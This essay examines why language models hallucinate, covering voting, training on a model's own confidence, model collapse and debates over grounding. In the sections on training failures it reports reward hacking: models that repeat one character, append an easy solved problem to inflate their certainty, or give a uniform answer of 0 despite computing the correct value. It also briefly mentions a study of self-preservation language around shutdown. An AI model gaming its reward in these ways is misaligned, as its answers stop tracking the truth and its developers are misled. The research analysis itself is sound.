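Voting can raise average accuracy even when it lowers accuracy on most questions, because the gains are larger than the losses. If 20% of a model's samples give the right answer and a wrong answer is more common, voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 20 points. If the right answer narrowly leads with 40% of the samples, voting can raise accuracy by up to 60 points.

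On these questions, the models were often wrong even when their samples strongly agreed. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time, which is better than Qwen's average. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than when its samples agreed least, though Llama's accuracy was close to chance throughout.

Bahuguna also found that a model can give different answers on different attempts while being certain each time, with almost zero entropy at the final word. When one of Qwen's samples disagreed with the most common answer to its question, the letter it gave was typically at least 780 million times as likely as the next-best option. Bahuguna infers that the written reasoning had already determined the answer before the model reached the letter.

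Using several different models makes the votes more independent, but less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the majority of nine AI judges was right 72% of the time, whereas a calculation that assumed independent errors predicted about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent votes that $n$ correlated ones are worth:

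$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the correlation between votes. The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of additional judges would be worth more than 2.6.

Majority voting does little for an open question when the model has no information about the answer. Three samples of Kalai's birthday produced three different dates, and from that disagreement a user can at least see not to rely on any of them. The risk is greater when a model assigns high probability to a wrong answer, because most samples then agree. Consistency is evidence of truth only for the kinds of question on which the model's most frequent answer is usually right, and more samples from the same model can't show which kinds those are. That requires comparing its answers with something else, such as an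 answer key, a document or a model that makes different mistakes.

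## What happens when a model learns from its own confidence or output?

Training can make the model itself more certain, whereas lowering the temperature or taking a vote only changes which answer a user sees. Since 2025, several research groups have trained models this way without using information about which answers were right, though mostly on maths problems rather than factual questions such as people's birthdays.

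### Rewarding certainty

Reinforcement learning for maths normally needs an answer key. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes solutions that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The same procedure works without a key if the rewards come from another source, such as the model's own certainty.

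Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used negative entropy as the reward:

$$R_{\text{entropy}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the solution, and $p_t(v)$ is the probability the model gave token $v$ at position $t$. The reward is zero if the model was certain of every token and negative otherwise.

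Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, used "self-certainty", which measures how far the model's probabilities are from treating all tokens as equally likely:

$$R_{\text{self-certainty}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,p_t\big) = -\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}\log\big(|V|\,p_t(v)\big)$$

$|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $U$ gives each of them a probability of $1/|V|$.

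Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens. If the model gave each one 25%, its entropy would be 2 bits and its self-certainty zero. If it gave one token 97% and the others 1% each, entropy would be 0.24 bits and self-certainty 3.0 bits. Cutting the unlikely tokens to 0.1% each would reduce entropy only to 0.03 bits but raise self-certainty to 5.5 bits. Both rewards increase as the model concentrates probability on one token, whether or not that token is correct, but only self-certainty can increase without limit.

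A third common reward uses votes. In the 2025 paper *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, the model answers each problem several times, and every solution that agrees with the most common answer earns a reward of 1.

### Early gains

All three rewards can raise accuracy. Prabhudesai and colleagues mostly trained models on the test questions, without the answers. Zhao and colleagues used 7,500 competition problems. Gao, Chen and colleagues trained 13,440 models and report in *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) that a single problem and ten training steps were enough to raise accuracy.

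| Study | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 (competition maths) | 76.2% | 82.3% |
| | | AIME 2024 (harder competition maths) | 11.0% | 27.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K (school word problems) | 67.3% | 79.2% |
| | | MATH500 | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| | | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3% | 15.3% |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 53.0% | 78.8% |
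| | | AMC 2023 (competition maths) | 44.1% | 70.3% |

When Zhao and colleagues trained their model with an answer key, it scored 82.6% on GSM8K and 63.6% on MATH500, only slightly higher than when they trained it without one. Training with the key lowered its LiveCodeBench score to 8.5%.

These results count against the strong form of the claim, because the models answered correctly more often after training that rewarded only certainty.

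Some of the experiments used outside evidence indirectly. Gao and colleagues used a single problem about the wind pressure on a sail. They chose it because the model solved it only some of the time, which they could only know from an answer key. (The key says 12.8 miles per hour, but the right answer is about 12.7.) They also found that accuracy peaked around the tenth step and then fell while entropy kept falling, so a developer needs questions with known answers to find the peak.

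The headline figures from Gao and colleagues are also the best of many runs. Average maths scores differed by up to a factor of two between runs with identical settings but different random seeds. For Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker at maths, the method raised the average only from 23.6% to 24.3%.

Some of the gains come from neater answers. Automatic marking typically requires the final answer in a box, and a model that leaves out the box gets no credit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, counted both kinds of success for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500. After 20 steps of training on its own certainty, the number of right answers in the right format had risen from 260 to 288. But the number of right answers in any format had gone from 291 to 289. After 40 steps it was down to 261. (The paper's text says 235, apparently because the table swaps the totals for right and wrong answers.)

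Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this explanation by rewarding models only for using the right format. Across their five tests, this raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 50.2% to 52.8%, while the entropy reward raised it to 57.7%. Format therefore seems to explain about a third of the entropy reward's gain. For Mistral-7B, the format reward raised accuracy on GSM8K from 38% to 39%, while the entropy reward raised it to 49%. GSM8K was the only test for which they trained on separate questions, so the model had not practised on the test questions.

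### Why certainty can improve answers

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what a vote-based reward does to a single problem. If the most common answer has probability $p$, then training to the optimum changes it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for departing from the earlier model. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 40% goes to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. The formula is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

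He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training made the model more certain of its existing top answer, whether right or wrong.

So training on a single problem, like taking a vote, mostly reinforces the answer the model already favours. But a model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on one can change its answers to others. He et al. picked six problems on which the highest-scoring solution was mostly wrong and trained the model on each separately. Its answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right.

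Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step adds up the changes computed from a batch of problems and applies the total to the whole model. In their measurements, a problem's own contribution made up less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore does little damage unless many wrong votes push the model in the same direction.

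They prove a simple case. Suppose that $G$ is the change to the model that correct labels would produce, and that chance flips each label with probability $\varepsilon$. The expected change is then

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{noisy}}] = (1-2\varepsilon)\,G$$

With 30% of the labels wrong, the model still moves in the right direction on average, at 40% of the speed.

Their measurements on Qwen3-1.7B-Base agree. They compared directions on a scale from 1 (the same) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). Flipping 20% of the labels at random gave a score of about 1. When they instead flipped 20% by a rule, marking the longest right solutions wrong and the shortest wrong ones right, the score fell to 0.29. At 31%, it was −0.13. The errors from majority votes behaved like the random flips.

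Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes for 20 steps. Before training, the most common answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH500, which were not used in training. Afterwards it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling the old model would have corrected by chance. Training with an answer key worked better, raising the accuracy of a 64-sample vote across all of MATH500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% after training on votes.

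Maths also suits learning without an answer key. The problem about the sail contains all the information needed to calculate the wind speed, so a model can improve by making fewer slips or reasoning more consistently. A question about Kalai's birthday contains no information about the date. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, entropy minimisation helps only if the model already gives good solutions a useful amount of probability and its confidence correlates with correctness on the questions at hand. Neither condition holds for a birthday the model has never seen.

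### How the training goes wrong

The gains usually don't last. In a 2026 study, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority votes and compared it with a copy trained on an answer key. The two did about equally well at first, but then the vote-trained model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Nearly every setting they tried, across five kinds of reward, eventually led to a decline. With the most stable settings, the decline came after about 1,000 steps. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, another 2026 study, also found that every such method eventually collapsed, and that the weakest model it tested, Llama3.1-8B, collapsed immediately.

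How a model fails depends on the reward. Rewarding a high product of all the token probabilities favours short solutions, because each extra token makes the product smaller. Rewarding low average entropy per token favours repetition, because a model can predict the next word of a repeated phrase with near certainty. When Zhao and colleagues tried the entropy reward on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model soon produced the same character in response to every prompt.

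Self-certainty held up better in their tests, but not in every version. When a fixed copy of the original model did the scoring, the model being trained learned after about 100 steps to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. The easy extra text raised its average certainty, and its accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current version of the model instead avoided this. But their main runs on the smaller models lasted only 58 steps, and He and colleagues found that self-certainty also declines, though more slowly than most other rewards.

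Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model stops reconsidering its answers. Over 40 steps, words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a correction, fell from 0.7% to 0.3% of Qwen2.5-3B's output. In Qwen3-4B, though, they levelled off at about four fifths of their original frequency. Accuracy fell as these words became rarer, but the experiment doesn't show that their decline caused the loss of accuracy.

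A repeated character would not mislead anyone, but *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also from 2026, gives an example closer to a hallucination. After 846 steps of training on majority votes, Qwen2.5-3B had to calculate how much sugar to dissolve in 100 g of water. It correctly worked out 68.4 g but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the maximum speed of a wheel. Every sample agreed, so both answers earned the full reward.

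As the claim predicts, the model's answers converged during training without an answer key, and they were false. The model could still calculate the amount of sugar, but it had learned to give the same answer every time because that earned more reward than giving the result of its calculation.

### Why more problems can make it worse

He and colleagues found that training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to rising rewards for wrong answers. Training did not collapse even on 32 problems chosen because the model's most common answer was nearly always wrong, and the model's scores on other tests improved.

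*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains this by a difference in learning speed. Some of a model's parameters affect its answer to only one problem, while others affect its answers to all of them, such as a general lean towards answering 0. With $N$ problems, each gets only $1/N$ of the training, so the model takes longer to settle on separate answers as $N$ grows. Training on any problem can strengthen the general lean, so it grows equally fast however many problems there are. With enough problems, the general lean takes over before the model settles on separate answers.

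In Ding's simplest case, each problem has two possible answers and the model votes with three samples. If one answer has probability $p$, the average push towards it is

$$F(p) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is zero at 50%, reaches its maximum of 0.096 at 79% and falls back to zero at 100%. While the problems are still below 79%, a small general lean grows. Ding's simulations collapsed when

$$\lambda^2 N \ln\frac{0.096}{F(p_0)} \gtrsim 2.6$$

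where $p_0$ is the initial probability of each problem's preferred answer and $\lambda$ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each problem. If $\lambda$ were 0.1, a model that started at 60% would collapse with about 370 problems or more, and one that started at 70% would need about 1,900. A model that started above 79% would not collapse at all.

Ding also trained a small neural network on its own votes. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory could rank runs by their risk of collapse, but its yes-or-no predictions were right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse.

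Wilson and colleagues found that errors cancel out over many problems, but they trained for only 20 steps, so their finding need not contradict Ding's. Over the nine steps they tracked, the total error grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors were unrelated, which suggests that the errors share a small common direction. This shared error could be too small to matter in 20 steps and still dominate after several hundred.

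Changing how the model votes can delay or prevent the decline. *Co-rewarding*, a 2025 paper, rewards a model for agreeing with the answers it gives to a reworded version of the question. The model's voting accuracy stayed stable in tests where it fell sharply under ordinary majority voting. Rewording adds no facts, but it penalises answers that depend on the question's wording.

### Does an answer key prevent overconfidence?

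Training with an answer key can also make a model too certain. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 maths problems with known answers. Before training, the model gave its right solutions higher probabilities than its wrong ones. Training made the model more accurate overall, but it also raised the probabilities of both right and wrong solutions and narrowed the gap between them, so the model's confidence became a worse guide to which solutions were right.

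Adding an entropy penalty to the training made this worse, and adding an entropy bonus reduced it. In another run, Jin and colleagues adjusted the bonus automatically to keep entropy close to its original level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose and ended higher than in the ordinary run, in which entropy collapsed.

A model can therefore become more accurate without becoming more certain, and outside evidence about its answers doesn't guarantee sensible confidence. Training a model on its own certainty also doesn't always make its confidence worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On MATH500, Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty separated right solutions from wrong ones better in a model trained on its own certainty than in one trained with an answer key.

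### What about facts?

The gains are much smaller on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects and depends more on knowledge than the maths tests do. Training on self-certainty raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 37.7% to 37.9%, while training with an answer key raised it to 40.3%. Across the seven models that Zhao and colleagues trained on maths, the change ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.8. Training on certainty might do little to improve a model's knowledge, but MMLU-Pro was also the only one of their tests that kept its original prompts, so the models had less to gain there from learning to handle a chat format.

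MMLU-Pro still requires considerable reasoning, and none of these experiments tested isolated facts such as birthdays. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, a 2026 study of learning from other models, gives some indirect evidence about such facts. The researchers sorted trivia questions by the entropy of one model's answers and checked which answers a second model had learned from ordinary text. The second model had learned 67% of the answers in the fifth of questions where the first was most certain, and 5% in the fifth where the first was least certain. The same facts seem to have been hard for both models to learn, probably because they are rare in text. On these facts, a model's own preferences contain little correct information to amplify.

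If a model has never seen a person's birthday, training it to be certain only makes it repeat one guess. Widely shared misconceptions could be worse, because a vote among the model's answers would reward any misconception that was already its most frequent answer. Wilson and colleagues expect that such errors would not cancel out, because the errors recur across many questions, but did not test this.

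### Learning from generated data

A model can also learn from its own output with no reward. Engineers train a second model on text generated by the first, a third on text generated by the second, and so on. Over many rounds, the models can first lose rare material and later produce a narrow range of output that bears little resemblance to the original data. This is usually called "model collapse", and Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to it in 2024. Ding treats it as a separate failure from the collapse in self-rewarded training, because it develops from one generation of models to the next.

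The room temperatures give the simplest example. The true temperatures have a mean of 20 degrees and a variance of 4. Suppose a program fits a bell curve to 100 readings, draws 100 new numbers from the curve, fits another curve to those, and repeats. It uses maximum likelihood, which means that it picks the curve under which the numbers are most probable. That curve has the same mean and variance as the numbers. Numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the mean of the curve they came from, so with $n$ numbers per round the expected variance shrinks slightly each time:

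$$\mathbb{E}[v_{k+1}] = \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)v_k = 0.99\,v_k$$

After 100 rounds, the expected variance is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original. A few runs that end with high variance pull this average up. The typical run ends with only about 13% of the original variance.

The mean also drifts, because each sample's mean is slightly off and the error carries over to the next curve. After 100 rounds, the variance of the mean across runs is 63% of the original variance, equal to the average variance the curve has lost. One run might end up centred on 18.4 degrees and another on 21.6.

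If somebody draws one guess from the curve for a randomly chosen room, the expected squared error is 8 both before the first round and after the hundredth, even though the guesses within a run have become more alike. But the program's mean has drifted, so the expected squared error of its best estimate rises from 4 to about 6.5.

The same happens with words. In the invented river example, the model gave the Oder 50%, the Oker (the right answer) 30% and the Oste 20%. Suppose engineers repeatedly sample its answers and reset its probabilities to the proportions in the sample. Eventually, one river reaches 100% by chance, and each river's chance of doing so equals its starting probability. The model's expected accuracy stays at 30% throughout. If the engineers instead trained it on the most common answer in each large sample, the Oder would nearly always reach 100% and the expected accuracy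 would fall to about zero.

So learning from unfiltered output reduces variety, but in these simple cases it does not make false answers more frequent. Real networks also make errors when they fit their data, and those errors can accumulate. Engineers may also push the model towards certainty. *A Model Can Help Itself*, a 2025 paper, trained maths models on their own unfiltered solutions, starting with a sampling temperature of 0.6, which favours the most likely tokens. This did better on average than entropy minimisation, but the two methods differed in temperature as well as training objective.

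Losing variety can lead a model to make false statements. If a fact appears in 1% of texts, a sample of 100 texts will miss it 37% of the time, and a model that learns only from that sample can't recover it. If the lost fact is that the Oker flows through Braunschweig, the loss is not itself a false statement. But when asked which river flows through the city, the model can either abstain or name the wrong one.

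### How much real data is enough?

The usual reply to worries about model collapse is that developers need not throw their real data away. In the bell-curve example, a little real data goes a long way. If a share $r$ of the $n$ numbers in each round consists of new, real readings, the expected variance settles at a fixed level, and the share of the true variance it loses is

$$\frac{1}{n(2r-r^2)+1-r}$$

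Another option is to keep everything. The program starts with 100 real readings, adds 100 generated numbers in every round and fits the curve to the whole collection. Round $k$ then reduces the expected variance by a factor of only $1 - 1/(nk^2)$, and the product of all these factors never falls below

$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

| Data in each round | Expected variance in the long run |
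|---|---|
| 100 generated numbers | falls towards 0 |
| 99 generated numbers, 1 new real reading | 66% of the true variance |
| 90 generated numbers, 10 new real readings | 95% |
| All earlier data, plus 100 generated numbers | 98% |

By the hundredth round of the last method, only 1% of the collection is real, but the curve has kept nearly all its spread. These percentages apply to a bell curve with two quantities to estimate. They aren't suitable targets for training a language model, which can lose far more information, including facts that appear in only a handful of texts.

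Keeping the original data preserves what the model learned from it, but the generated numbers add no further information about any room.

Checking the output can improve on the original. Suppose that a share $q$ of a model's statements are true, and that a checker accepts true statements with probability $a$ and false ones with probability $b$. Among the accepted statements, the odds of truth are

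$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

If 60% of the statements are true and the checker accepts 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, then 86% of the accepted statements are true. If a second model reproduces that proportion and the checker filters its output too, the figure rises to 96%. Even a weak checker raises the proportion, as long as it accepts true statements more often than false ones. But if it accepts one particular falsehood every time, that falsehood will become more common with each round, much as the shared rule misled the model in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues.

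He and colleagues recommend checks that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as running a program against its tests or using software to verify a proof. They tried a weaker version with puzzles in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination is hard, but checking one takes simple arithmetic, so they asked the model to judge its own solutions. This worked much better than an entropy reward. After about 200 steps the model began to exploit its own judgements and their accuracy fell, but it later recovered and the model kept improving.

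They class this as an external reward, although the same model did the judging. The judging could help because the puzzle contains everything the model needs to check a solution. A model can't check a birthday that way. If it wrote 10,000 biographies with random birthdays, a clerk checking them against a public register would reject all but about 27. A second model trained on those 27 could learn the right dates, but it would still have to guess the other 9,973.

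## Is hallucination a failure of grounding?

A careful argument for the grounding view, which Barros and Luthra both hold, has three premises:

1. A system's statements about the world are reliably true only if the world can correct its mistakes.
2. A language model learns by predicting text, so only text corrects it.
3. The model produces a plausible continuation whether or not it has evidence for one.

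If all three are true, we should expect a model to produce fluent falsehoods wherever plausible text differs from the truth. When asked for Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 answered "3 July", which would look like a normal answer whatever the real date was.

### Models that never act

The theory of perception that inspired the claim supports the first two premises. *Generating meaning* (2024), by Pezzulo, Parr, Clark, Friston and colleagues, compares chatbots with living things. Both have generative models, but an animal learns its model by acting and predicting what it will sense as a result, so its actions constantly test the model. A language model learns passively from data that others produced. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that learning through action is essential to genuine understanding, and suggest that future AI systems could learn this way before, or instead of, learning passively.

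Acting on the world helps an animal tell causes from correlations. Clark (2024), in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, gives the example of a cat. Clark usually sees the cat and the furniture together, but neither causes the other, whereas treading on the cat's tail causes wailing and scratching. A text model has only written descriptions of what happened when other people acted, and it can't run a new experiment itself.

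This might explain why a model would confuse causes with correlations, but it doesn't explain the false birthdays. People learn a stranger's birthday from another person or from a record, so somebody with a lifetime of practical experience would guess Kalai's birthday no better than DeepSeek-V3 did. The argument is also about understanding, but a system can be right without understanding anything, as a birth register usually is about dates of birth.

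Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, start from the same theory but consider passivity a matter of degree. A chatbot's output affects the world when users follow its advice or publish its text, but the model lacks a fast way to register those effects. An animal continually senses the results of its actions, whereas developers trained a new model only about once a year, and little information about the old model's effects reached it.

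Kulveit and colleagues also explain hallucination in a way that doesn't depend on action. Unlike human sensory input, training text doesn't come from a single place and time. They compare it to overheard conversations that switch every few minutes to different speakers in a different year. A listener who heard that a woman had drawn her sword and called for the death of heretics would have to consider whether the speakers were discussing medieval history, a fantasy story or a video game.

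A simple formula shows the effect. The best possible text predictor averages over the kinds of text it might be reading:

$$p(w\mid s)=\sum_c p(c\mid s)\,p(w\mid s,c)$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $w$ is the next word and $c$ is the kind of text. Suppose a passage about the river in Braunschweig has an 80% chance of being factual and naming the Oker, and a 20% chance of coming from a novel and naming an invented river. The best predictor will give the invented river a probability of 20%. That is an accurate prediction about text, so more text of the same kind won't correct it. If a heading shows that the passage comes from an encyclopedia, the invented river's probability falls to almost zero. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest giving models more stable context during training.

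They also suggest marking which words are the model's and which are the user's, because a model's output becomes part of its input. During training, as Barros notes, a model predicts each word from real text, but in use it predicts from what it has just written, so one mistake can lead to others. A chatbot that has wrongly given Kalai's birthday as 3 July may add that Kalai's star sign is Cancer, which is the correct sign for that date.

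### Words without things

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything except to the people who read them. He called this the symbol grounding problem and compared it to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more Chinese characters, never to the things they refer to, such as a horse.

Harnad's solution was to connect some symbols to what a system senses, so that other words can get their meaning from those. For example, somebody who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a definition. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad discusses chatbots in terms of this distinction between direct grounding through the senses and indirect grounding through words. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still teaches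 the dictionary argument and concludes that text is as ungrounded as any other set of symbols.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make a similar argument using an imagined octopus. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns and starts replying in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, and when the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, it can say "Cool idea, great job!" because that reply followed similar messages before. But when the islander faces a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

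The argument's practical prediction has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that newer models often give plausible answers to questions such as how to build a coconut catapult. This doesn't settle whether the models mean anything by those answers, since the octopus might also become good enough to fool the islander every time.

But meaning is different from truth. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and warn against confusing this with facts about the world, because speakers can lie or be mistaken. Even if they are right that a text predictor can't learn meaning, it doesn't follow that its sentences are false.

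A statement has to refer to something before it can be false. If "3 July" referred to nothing, DeepSeek-V3's answer would be meaningless rather than wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly hold that anything that can represent the world can also misrepresent it, and that a system doesn't have to be accurate to represent it. For example, prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does them much less harm than a missed predator.

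Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models refer to things because they meet two conditions. First, the model's internal states carry information about the world. This information can arrive indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word from others. Second, learning has selected those states because they carry that information. Post-training can do this if it rewards factual accuracy, since an answer's accuracy depends on the world.

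The second condition is easier to meet for some facts than for others, because human raters reward the answers they believe to be true. A rater who doesn't know Kalai's birthday and doesn't look it up will give a confident "3 July" the same reward as the right date. In a later blog post with the same title, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that text prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains. For example, a model that predicts legal moves in a board game may come to track the positions of the pieces because this improves its predictions.

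Other philosophers disagree. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, accepts that reference is the kind of grounding that matters here but holds that the problem remains unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what a model gains from reference if having it isn't evidence that the model understands language. In a comment on the blog post, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that a thermometer's reading also correlates with temperature, but the thermometer understands nothing.

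Whether models understand language matters little for hallucination. The thermometer in the earlier example is a good objection to the idea that they do, but it improved the estimate of the room's temperature because its reading depended on that temperature. A chatbot's answer about a birthday needs to depend on the birthday in the same way, whether or not the chatbot understands what a birthday is.

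### Can the world correct a model through text?

Text can provide that dependence. If France moved its capital to Lyon, people would write about it, and a model trained on the new text would answer "Lyon". *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* compares the model's position to a second Plato's cave. People in the first cave see only shadows of the world, and the model in the second receives only what those people say. The model is further from the world, but its input still depends on what they see.

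Coelho Mollo and Millière cite evidence that models learn some of the world's structure this way. Researchers could estimate the coordinates of cities from language models' internal representations better than chance, and the estimates were more accurate for larger models. In another experiment, researchers gave GPT-3 a few colour names with the numbers that computers use for those colours, and it then produced good numbers for other colour names. Its training text may have included some of these pairs. Coelho Mollo and Millière also concede that a matching structure isn't enough for reference, because it is easy to find some way to match almost any two sets of things.

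The second premise is therefore misleading. Training text is an external constraint. It carries information about the world, so it indirectly corrects a model on subjects that people describe often and accurately, though much less on facts that they rarely mention. Text can also make a model less accurate on subjects that most people get wrong. If 70% of the texts on a subject repeated a misconception, the best text predictor would give it a probability of 70%, and training would penalise a model that gave it less.

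Adding other kinds of data wouldn't necessarily solve this. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives. A model trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would learn far more than a text model about how objects look and move, but it would still be learning from people's experience rather than its own. It would also have no information about Kalai's birthday unless somebody in the recordings had mentioned it or seen it written down.

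The second premise is also out of date for many current systems. As Coelho Mollo and Millière note in the blog post, developers now combine language models with search, external memory and tools that run code, and some train robots on the results of their own actions. Bender and Koller applied their argument to code by imagining a model trained on every Java program on GitHub but never on what the programs do when they run. A coding agent can now run its program, read the error message and try again. The message depends on what the program did, even if most programmers would have expected the program to work.

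Letting a model act, though, makes it more truthful only if the feedback it gets depends on the fact in question. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a model whose output affects its later training could learn to reduce prediction error by changing the world to match its predictions. A text model could do this by changing only the text used in later training, as when a chatbot's successor learns from biographies the chatbot invented.

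The first premise also needs narrowing. In maths, a model can find some of its own mistakes without outside evidence. For facts that nobody can work out by reasoning, the premise is plausible if it allows the correction to have come earlier and through other people. Requiring a fresh check for every answer would be too strict, since few people who say that Paris is the capital of France have checked recently.

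### Must the model answer?

A model with no evidence about a birthday can avoid stating a false one by declining to answer. The grounding view therefore depends on the third premise. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) defend the strongest form of this premise in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*. They argue that hallucination follows from the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all chatbots. A transformer relates each token to other tokens and then has to produce another one. In their view, it cannot pause or abstain, so it produces coherent text even when it has no contact with what the text is about.

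Ackermann and Emanuilov, drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, say that human understanding rests on living in time, having moods and caring about things, all of which rule out many continuations before a person considers them. For example, a model asked how Galileo influenced Aristotle might write a fluent explanation, because both names often occur near words about astronomy and philosophy. A person who knows the history would see that Aristotle died many centuries before Galileo was born. They acknowledge that current models are less likely to make this mistake, and that a model that makes it often gives the right dates when asked directly.

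A transformer does have to produce a token, but the token doesn't have to be part of a factual claim. "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and a model will produce it if training has made it probable enough. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, consistently declined to diagnose the missing mole when Vohra gave no patient details. Ackermann and Emanuilov themselves say that post-training rewards complete answers and penalises refusals. Those rewards are a reason to expect guessing, but developers can change them without replacing the transformer.

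Their evidence is also thin. They present one GPT-4 output for each of seven prompts, and five of the prompts are requests to continue a story. In one continuation, a man who has finished his coffee picks up a vacuum cleaner and goes to the opera. The story is strange, but it makes no factual claim that could be wrong. The clearest false statement is that Marie Curie discovered nuclear fission in 1950, 16 years after her death. In a larger experiment with 12 models, they measured how often the models used the language of self-preservation when told about a shutdown, which is little evidence about factual errors.

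Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that search and other tools reduce factual errors, but they regard these tools as "scaffolding" that hides the fault. This makes their theory hard to test on finished products, because they can attribute every success to the scaffolding and every failure to the transformer. They do propose a fairer test, which is whether models without these tools make more errors about time, mood and the use of objects than about other subjects, but seven selected examples can't show this.

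### Three things called grounding

People in this debate use "grounding" for at least three relations. Harnad, Bender and Koller, and Coelho Mollo and Millière mainly mean reference, the relation between a word and a thing. Engineers who call a chatbot's answer grounded usually mean that a document supplied to the chatbot supports the answer. Pezzulo and colleagues want a model's knowledge to come from acting in the world and sensing the results.

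A system can have any one of these kinds of grounding without the others. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, DeepSeek-V3's answer referred to Kalai and to a real date, but the chatbot had no document to support it and no experience of acting in the world. A simple program that copies the date from a web page has a document to support its answer, even if its symbols mean nothing to it. A robot that has learned to stack cups has acted in the world and sensed the results, but this gives it no information about Kalai.

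Of the three kinds of grounding, only a document would have corrected DeepSeek-V3's answer about Kalai's birthday. The grounding view is therefore most convincing when "grounding" means that an answer depends on evidence about the particular thing it describes. Language models may also lack reference or a body, but that doesn't explain why a model gets the capital of France right and Kalai's birthday wrong.

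### The lucky guess

Suppose DeepSeek-V3 had tried a fourth time and happened to give Kalai's real birthday. That answer would be as much a hallucination as "3 July" if the term means an unsupported statement, but it wouldn't be one if the term means a false statement.

Philosophers call a similar case a veridical hallucination. One of the Danish patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome saw a red dog that wasn't there. If a real red dog had been standing there by coincidence, the patient's experience would have matched the world, but the patient would still have been hallucinating. In a 1980 paper on such cases, the philosopher David Lewis argued that seeing also requires that a different scene would have produced a correspondingly different experience. The lucky birthday guess fails the same test, because DeepSeek-V3 would have given the same answer if Kalai had been born on another day.

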